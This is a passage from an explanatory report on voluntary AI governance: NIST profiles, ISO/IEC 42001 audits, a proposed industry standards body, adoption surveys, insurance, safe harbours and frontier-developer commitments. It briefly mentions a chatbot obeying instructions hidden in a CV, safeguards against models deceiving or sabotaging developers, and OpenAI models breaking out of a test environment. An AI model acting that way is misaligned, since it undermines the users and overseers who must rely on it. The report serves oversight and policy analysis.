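NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. Its generative AI profile, released on 26 July 2024, covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including copyright breaches, confidently stated falsehoods and help with building weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions in response. If the retailer's vendor replaced the screener's score with a chatbot's summary of each application, the retailer would need new tests, because the chatbot might, for example, invent a qualification or obey instructions that an applicant had hidden in a CV.

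NIST is developing more profiles. It scheduled a January 2026 workshop on a preliminary profile for AI and cybersecurity. According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, that profile adds AI priorities to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework rather than replacing it. In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

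NIST is also revising the framework itself. It originally expected to do so once organisations had several years of experience with it. But in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST had not finished the revision when it announced the critical infrastructure profile, so companies were still using version 1.0.

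NIST will presumably remove the outcome under govern that concerns diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. The retailer's comparison of men and women may remain, because version 1.0 treats harmful bias separately, as one of the characteristics that companies should test for, and the instruction does not mention it. The generative AI profile lists environmental impacts and "information integrity" among its 12 risks, so NIST would need to edit the profile too if it applied the instruction there.

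The episode also shows that one instruction from the White House can override what NIST settled through workshops and public comment, because NIST belongs to the executive branch.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, after their joint committee on AI drafted it. The committee's members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute. Each sends experts to the drafting groups and casts one vote on the draft. Under ISO's rules, members reach consensus when no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, even if they don't all agree. At the main voting stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

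The standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its use of AI. An organisation must assess risks, consider the effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and an organisation can leave one out if it justifies this in writing.

Our retailer could apply for a certificate. An auditor would check that the retailer had a procedure for assessing its screener, that it had followed the procedure and that managers had reviewed the results. The auditor would not require a ratio of 0.8, because the standard sets no pass mark for bias, much as ISO 14001 sets none for pollution. Unlike the NIST framework, though, certification involves someone outside the retailer who examines its records and can refuse to certify it.

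The value of certification depends on the auditor, whom the audited company pays. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a national body examines the certifiers. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, accredited the inspection company Bureau Veritas (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). ISO (2025) published rules specifically for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 itself.

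By then some large companies already had certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 covering its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. Customers can't infer much from it about other AWS services. In November 2025, AWS passed its first surveillance audit, a yearly check between full audits, with no findings.

### Who can take part

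Taking part in NIST's process costs little money, since the framework is free to read and anyone can comment without joining an organisation, but it does take time. A large technology company has policy staff who can answer a technical request within three weeks, while a small clinic that has just bought a transcription tool probably never hears of the request. Organisations that use AI but don't build it are therefore likely to be underrepresented, even though the framework is meant for them.

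Taking part in ISO's process is much more expensive. An expert has to join a national committee, which charges members a fee in some countries, including the United States, and then follow drafts and international meetings for years. Employers usually pay for this. Large companies, consultancies and certifiers have good reason to send people, while civil society groups rarely have the budget. A multinational may also have employees on several national committees. Each country has one vote, but this protects small countries only if they have experts to send.

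Readers also have to pay for the standards, and ISO/IEC 42006 alone costs 159 Swiss francs. A company that wants a certificate has to buy the main standard, prepare the paperwork and hire an auditor. Small companies can prepare with fewer staff if they have fewer systems, but the fixed costs are a greater burden for them.

Some countries have no local certifier yet. In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched a centre to build skills in Africa for assessing AI systems. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reported that certification there depends on validated methods, trained staff and accreditation. Until those exist, companies in Eswatini that want a certificate have to bring in an auditor from abroad.

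### The developers' own standards body

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are both too general to tell a frontier developer how to test a model before release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a specialised body for this. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led body that would vet the most capable models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need scarce technical staff and a lot of computing power.

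His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were already discussing it before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace of development. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

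Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By early December the companies had not announced a launch.

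*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, has the fullest description of the plan outside The Information itself. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, explain how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do the testing alone.

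Membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The body would set the thresholds for which models need assessing, which gives its founders some power over their competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quoted a post in which Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

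Meta's absence would be a problem for a different reason, because Meta could free-ride on the others' precautions. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and wanted each company to answer for its own products. Yet a few days later Meta signed the White House Accord. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This commits Meta to much less than joining a body that assesses its models would.

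The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can review its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business. No law would require AI developers to join the new body, and its enforcement powers had not been set out when Stan wrote. As planned in September, it would have been more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years than FINRA. Accrediting auditors could make it stronger than that, particularly if customers or insurers began to require accredited audits.

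Business Today reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, saw no need for the limited antitrust waiver Anthropic had proposed. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the body could not wait for the US government to take the lead.

### How many companies use a standard

The largest study of what deployers disclose is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers picked mainly large companies, weighted the sample towards sectors where AI poses more risk to workers, and aimed for about 60% of companies to be from developed markets. They collected each company's annual reports, policies and web pages, and had a language model use these documents to fill in a questionnaire. The model could record an answer only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts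 spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

Of these companies, 43.7% had published an AI strategy or guidelines, but only 13% named a formal governance framework that they followed. (One graphic in the report gives 28.7% instead. That looks like a mistake. The report also finds that 27% of the companies with a strategy name a framework, which comes to about 12% of the whole sample and leaves little room for a figure as high as 28.7%.)

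Even the 13% overstates the use of voluntary standards. Of that group, 53% cited the EU AI Act, which is a law, though nearly half of those companies were based outside the EU. Only 12% cited the NIST framework and 10% cited ISO/IEC standards on AI, or roughly 46 and 39 of the 2,972 companies sampled, less than 2% each. In the same group, 43.6% cited something that wasn't on the researchers' list of frameworks, often an internal approach.

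Uptake varied by industry. About 34% of communication services companies named a framework, as did 27% of information technology companies, 24% of financial companies and 2.9% of energy companies. The foundation and UNESCO suggest that companies formalise their controls earlier where AI is more central to their business. That seems right, although customers and regulators also already ask companies in these industries the most questions about data.

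The gap between having a strategy and having a working control is even larger. While 40% of companies reported that a board or committee oversees AI, only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% a formal register of their AI models. The retailer in the hiring example started with such a list, because a company that doesn't know which systems it runs can't assess them.

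These figures measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what companies do. A company may test its systems carefully and publish nothing about it, and the study would count it as having provided no evidence. I expect this matters most for practices such as keeping model registers, which companies have little reason to advertise. Nobody also checked whether the companies that named a framework followed it, so some may not have. The sample leans towards large companies, so the share among all businesses is almost certainly lower than 13%.

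Surveys of managers tend to produce different numbers from outside assessments, partly because managers report practices that outsiders cannot see and partly because they may want to look good. Results also depend on the question and the sample. McKinsey, the consultancy, found that 88% of companies in its 2025 survey used AI in at least one business function. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by EVS, Estonia's national standards body, 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI that year. McKinsey's respondents work in many countries and often for large companies, whereas most European enterprises are small. Both numbers can be right, but they would give very different estimates of the share of AI-using companies that have AI policies.

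Deloitte, another consultancy, found that 14% of boards regularly discuss AI. The gap between this figure and the 40% with board or committee oversight suggests that many companies have assigned someone responsibility for AI without spending much time on it, though the two studies covered different companies.

| Source | Whom it covers | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Survey respondents | AI in at least one business function | 88% |
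| EVS, 2025 | Enterprises in the EU | Use of AI | 20% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 mostly large companies, from public documents | Published AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Same | Same | Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Same | Same | Names any formal framework | 13% |
| Same | Same | Names the NIST framework | About 1.6% |
| Same | Same | Names an ISO/IEC standard on AI | About 1.3% |
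| Same | Same | Has a formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
| Deloitte | Company boards | Regular discussion of AI | 14% |

Certificates are a third kind of evidence, and they are harder to fake than survey answers because an auditor has to sign them. But the number of certificates doesn't measure how many companies are safe or even how many are certified, since one company can hold several and a single certificate may cover only a few products, as AWS's did. About 39 companies in that sample cited ISO/IEC standards, so roughly that many at most held a certificate and said so. Some may have cited a standard without being audited against it.

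Most of the organisations that publish these figures have something to gain from them. McKinsey and Deloitte sell advice on adopting and governing AI. PwC sells similar services and audits, and its 2025 survey of investors found that 42% wanted more transparency about companies' AI investments. The Thomson Reuters Foundation invites companies to fill in its disclosure survey, which is based on UNESCO's ethics recommendation. Ten investors with $1.2 trillion under management support the project and can nominate companies for it. A finding that companies disclose too little suits everyone involved, but that does not make it false. The full classification rules are available only on request, so readers cannot easily check how the researchers coded borderline cases.

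The same caution applies to claims that governance brings financial benefits. The foundation and UNESCO cite research by the company Thomson Reuters in which organisations with visible AI strategies were twice as likely to report revenue growth from AI as those with informal approaches. As in the pollution studies, self-selection could explain the result, because a well-run company is more likely both to write a strategy and to make money from AI, whether or not the strategy helped.

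### Reporting to the OECD

Some of these problems arise because every company describes its practices in its own words. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework in which organisations answer the same questions about how their practices compare with the code. The questions cover how they identify and manage risks, what they disclose, how they govern AI internally, how they mark AI-generated content, what safety research they do and how they contribute to global interests.

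OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 submissions, from organisations in various countries and sectors, and describes its findings as preliminary. Because the organisations answered the same questions, readers can compare their answers on each point, which is hard to do with companies' sustainability reports. But the organisations volunteered and described their own conduct. Those with the fewest risk practices to report are the least likely to submit anything, so the submissions are more useful as examples than as a measure of how the industry behaves.

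The Hiroshima code was an option on the foundation and UNESCO's list of frameworks, but fewer companies cited it than cited the NIST framework or the ISO/IEC standards. That means at most a few dozen of the wider group of 2,972 companies cited it.

A company's size probably affects whether it reports. In the foundation and UNESCO's sample, about 51% of companies worth at least $50 billion reported a body that oversees AI, compared with 30% of companies worth less than $2 billion. The shares were 46.5% and 22% for staff or other resources dedicated to AI governance, and 16.4% and 6% for independent advice on AI ethics. Region explains some of this gap too, since half of the smaller companies were in Asia and 45% of the larger ones were in North America, and companies in the two regions have different disclosure habits. Even the smaller companies in this comparison are large by ordinary standards.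 A company worth $1.5 billion can afford a compliance department, while the data leave out a small family business that screens job applicants with the same software as our retailer.

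## How buyers, insurers and law turn voluntary practices into expected ones

Few companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO sample named a voluntary AI standard that they follow. Outsiders can lead more companies to adopt one even if no law requires it. A customer can make certification a condition of sale, an insurer can refuse to cover a company that doesn't test its systems, and a court can accept a recognised practice as evidence of care. So far there is more evidence of pressure from the law than from buyers or insurers.

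### Buyers

A vendor that wants a contract has to meet the buyer's terms, which may include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a right to test the system or a promise to report changes to the model. Ford's demand that its suppliers certify to ISO 14001 shows that a large buyer can spread a standard this way.

There is much less evidence that buyers of AI do the same. A company that got certified to win contracts would advertise its certificate, so the tiny number of companies that cite an ISO/IEC standard on AI is a sign of weak demand. Most companies in the sample probably buy more AI than they sell, though, so demand could still be strong in a few markets, such as cloud computing, where AWS is certified. Small buyers also have little bargaining power. Our retailer is one of many customers of the company that makes its hiring screener, and may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

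The US government buys enough to set terms for vendors, but it has used its contracts mainly for purposes other than requiring AI risk practices. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal purchasing policy, told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must also collect documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy, but a vendor can meet all these terms without a safety certificate.

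A powerful buyer can also push a vendor to drop precautions. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk when it refused. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the dispute as a reason to worry about how much discretion the executive branch has over AI companies.

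State law affects how contracts can divide liability. Colorado's law on automated decisions is due to take effect in January 2027. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it makes a developer liable only for uses that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to by contract. If our retailer used its warehouse screener to decide promotions, the vendor would probably not be liable unless the contract mentioned promotions. The retailer also could not use an indemnity clause to shift liability for its own discrimination to the vendor, because the law voids such clauses (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

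### Insurers

An insurer that pays for accidents wants fewer of them, and it can examine a customer before selling a policy. American nuclear utilities insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating can therefore raise a utility's premiums even if nothing goes wrong.

AI insurance has nothing as well established. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. Their release doesn't show how many insurers use them. An exclusion gives the retailer no reason to follow any particular standard unless another insurer will sell the missing cover to companies that pass an audit. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in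 2025 to offer this kind of cover, using its own standard. Claims records showing that audited companies lose less and pay lower premiums would be better evidence that the idea works.

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are few yet for AI. A fault in one widely used model could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. The catastrophes that frontier developers test for could cause more damage than any policy would cover, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the risk.

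### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

Lawmakers can also reward a practice without requiring it. A safe harbour protects an organisation from some liability if it has followed a named practice, and Colorado was the first state to offer one on a large scale for AI. Its 2024 AI Act obliged companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could demonstrate that care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. This would have given our retailer a good legal reason to work through the framework's four functions and keep a record of the results.

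That safe harbour never took effect, because the legislature delayed the act until 30 June 2026 and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care, the required risk programme and the affirmative defences, so following the NIST framework gives a company no special protection under the Colorado statute. Companies must now tell people about automated decisions and offer human review of adverse ones. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the law's January 2027 start date.

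Shook, Hardy & Bacon think many businesses had already adopted procedures to prepare for the old law and must now decide whether to keep them. If the firm is right, the prospect of a safe harbour changed how businesses behaved for a while, and the law's repeal removed their reason to continue.

Texas still offers a legal defence tied to voluntary AI risk frameworks. Under its Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The defence has limited practical value because the act mostly bans intentional misconduct. Unequal results are not enough to prove intent to discriminate, so hiring one group at 0.7 times the rate of another would not by itself break the act. Few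 companies will both need the defence and qualify for it, because those that intend to discriminate are unlikely to have a careful NIST programme.

A judge would also have to decide what substantial compliance means for a document that has no pass-or-fail requirements. Because the Texas act refers to the latest version of the profile, an edit that the White House orders can change the terms of a defence under the act.

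### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

A company can also create a legal duty for itself by making a promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company that advertises outside testing of every model but doesn't do it could be liable even though no law required the testing.

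The FTC has used this power to enforce privacy promises. In 2012 it finalised a settlement with Facebook over claims that the company had broken its promises to users about their data, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order that lasts 20 years and can fine the company for breaching it. An AI developer could therefore break a safety promise once without paying much.

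Safety promises are also harder to test than privacy promises. Cato suggests that the FTC could enforce the commitments in the White House Accord because the companies made them publicly. It also asks who would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect the company from a lawsuit. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of it. This power covers only what a company has said, so a developer can avoid it by staying silent.

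### The safety framework becomes a duty

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. In about two years, publishing a framework went from company policy to a public promise at Seoul to a legal duty. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice.

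The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would publish information about their systems and independent outsiders would check their claims. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted most of the report's approach to publishing but little of its outside checking. According to CSIS, the legislature added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether they used one.

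Amendments weakened other provisions too. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

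California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates. They must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk, review it every year and publish material changes within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties if a company fails to publish the framework, makes false statements about it or doesn't follow it, which includes ignoring a threshold it published there.

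The first public dispute came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" cybersecurity category in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect measures.

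The good-faith exemption in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* would not necessarily settle such a dispute, because it covers misleading statements, and the penalty for not following a framework is separate. A court would have to decide what the framework, which OpenAI wrote itself, required. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI that autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in.

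Outsiders can also find it hard to know whom the law covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above the threshold, from xAI and OpenAI, though the true number is probably higher.

New York and Illinois have since followed California, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York deliberately matched California's approach. The remaining differences in CSIS's comparison are mostly about who checks the developer. The table also includes the European Union's code of practice, which works differently.

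| Rule | Outside evaluation | Whistleblower protection | Time to report a serious incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose its choice | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, but the developer must disclose its choice | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
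| EU code of practice | Required, with exceptions | Yes, backed by a separate EU directive | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

These state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override them. CSIS suggests that the state laws could instead serve as a model for the national one.

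### California's auditor laws

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that address the lack of independent verification in AI. Neither law requires any company to have an audit, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving auditors, called "independent verification organizations", which must show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. A company may pay its auditor market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs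 to comply with state law.

The incentive to hire an approved auditor comes from the courts. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A company can present the audit as evidence that it took care, but the victim can still win, so this protection is much weaker than a safe harbour. An audit that finds serious problems may also help the victim's case, which gives the companies with the most to hide a reason not to commission one. This would be adverse selection, in the terms used in the pollution studies.

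An earlier, more ambitious draft included a state commission that would write both minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The final version dropped the commission. However, California did make independent child-safety audits mandatory for companion chatbots the day after it adopted the auditor laws, as Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reported.

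### The EU code of practice

The European Union imposed legal duties first and added a voluntary code of practice afterwards. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act gives little detail on how to do this, so the code sets out specific measures.

Signing the EU code places more requirements on a company's safety framework than California does. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so the company no longer chooses everything that goes into it. The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

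Developers can rely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but only official European standards give them a formal presumption of compliance. Developers that sign the code can still be fined, though the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets the amount. A company that doesn't sign can expect more questions about its methods. Meta declined to sign in 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the act, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These choices had little direct consequence for the first year, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

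### Do legal consequences make firms promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. A commitment worded that way is hard to break. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives developers' lawyers another reason to prefer vague language.

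Stelling and colleagues did their study before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the only cause of the drift. Competition could also produce it, and several frameworks already measured risk relative to what competitors do.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a developer has promised an outside test that would delay a release by two weeks and cost it $20 million in sales each week. Skipping the test would save $40 million, while California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. A fine this small gives the developer little reason either to keep the promise or to delete it. Bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more. A larger fine would make developers more likely to keep their promises, but also more careful about making any.

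Laws can address this objection by giving companies less choice over what they commit to. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to publish a framework on listed subjects and justify any material change, but they can still fill it with weak commitments. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The EU code goes further by specifying what a framework must contain. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says the required level of detail is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The objection is therefore strongest against laws that enforce only what a company volunteers.

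### Who writes the rules

The other worry is that leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. CSIS found that legislators and regulators everywhere heard from largely the same firms, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also published a model framework for lawmakers. The strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Cato similarly complains that smaller companies had no say in the White House Accord, a standard that courts might later apply to them.

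In August 2026, a month after its own models broke out of a test environment, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. It now wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen security. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who warned that the cost of such requirements could create a "moat" around established companies but accepted that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI had itself told Governor Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

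SB 53's revenue threshold undercuts much of the moat argument for now. A start-up with $20 million in sales doesn't have to publish a framework, and the stricter rules would burden it only if legislators later extended them to smaller firms. Incumbents also didn't write the rules alone. Researchers and civil society groups took part in the same processes, and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, led the EU working group on reducing technical risks. The companies disagreed about SB 53, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic backed. Consulting them makes practical sense because they hold much of the technical knowledge.

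The evidence of industry influence is stronger for what the laws leave out. Mandatory outside evaluation was dropped from both the California and New York bills before they became law, and CSIS links this to industry opposition. The omission does little harm to new competitors, but it deprives the public of this independent check on the developers with the most capable models.

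## What frontier developers have promised and whether they kept it

California and New York let developers decide whether outsiders examine their safety work, so outside review depends heavily on the companies' voluntary promises. The leading developers have made three main sets of promises to governments: eight commitments to the White House in 2023, a pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord in September 2026.

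### The eight commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, and let outsiders do the same (this is called red-teaming);
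2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise audio and images that AI has generated;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
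8. use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help workers and students prepare for it.

The Biden administration meant the commitments as a stopgap. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), companies would take these steps immediately while the government worked on regulation. The companies said they would keep them until regulations covering the same subjects took effect. Nobody withdrew the commitments when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so they formally still apply.

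The White House's July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could have released new models for years without the commitments covering any of them. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

### Scores for 16 companies

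Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 signatories had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that kept to the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

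The researchers then looked for evidence to answer each question for each company, 480 answers in all. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. An AI search tool suggested extra pages, which the researchers read themselves. A company got a yes only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described.

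The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of 30 questions), and Apple scored lowest at 13% (about four). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain some of its low score.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment was scored on three questions, about security practices, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. The companies got eight yeses out of a possible 48, all from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Without these questions, the overall average would rise only to about 57%, so weight security is not the main reason for the low scores.

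A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that a company had kept its promise, so the company may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well without describing its defences, because a description could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise on the seven questions about public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish that information.

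The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. It has no comparison group and does not measure what each company was doing before it signed. The AI search tool looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, although no company signed until July. A program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws could therefore count as a promise kept even if it had started that spring.

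The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each got at least 60%. Membership itself probably raised a company's score, since two of the 30 questions are about forums for sharing information. All six also signed in the first group, where Inflection was the only non-member, so the data can't separate the effect of joining the Forum from that of signing early. Both may just be signs of a large company that publishes a lot.

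Wang and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor them and did not ask companies to report what they had done. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, suit each company's business, and let the public verify the results. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing.

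### From one safety framework to twelve

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it asked companies to publish a specific kind of document, the frontier safety framework. Anthropic had published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

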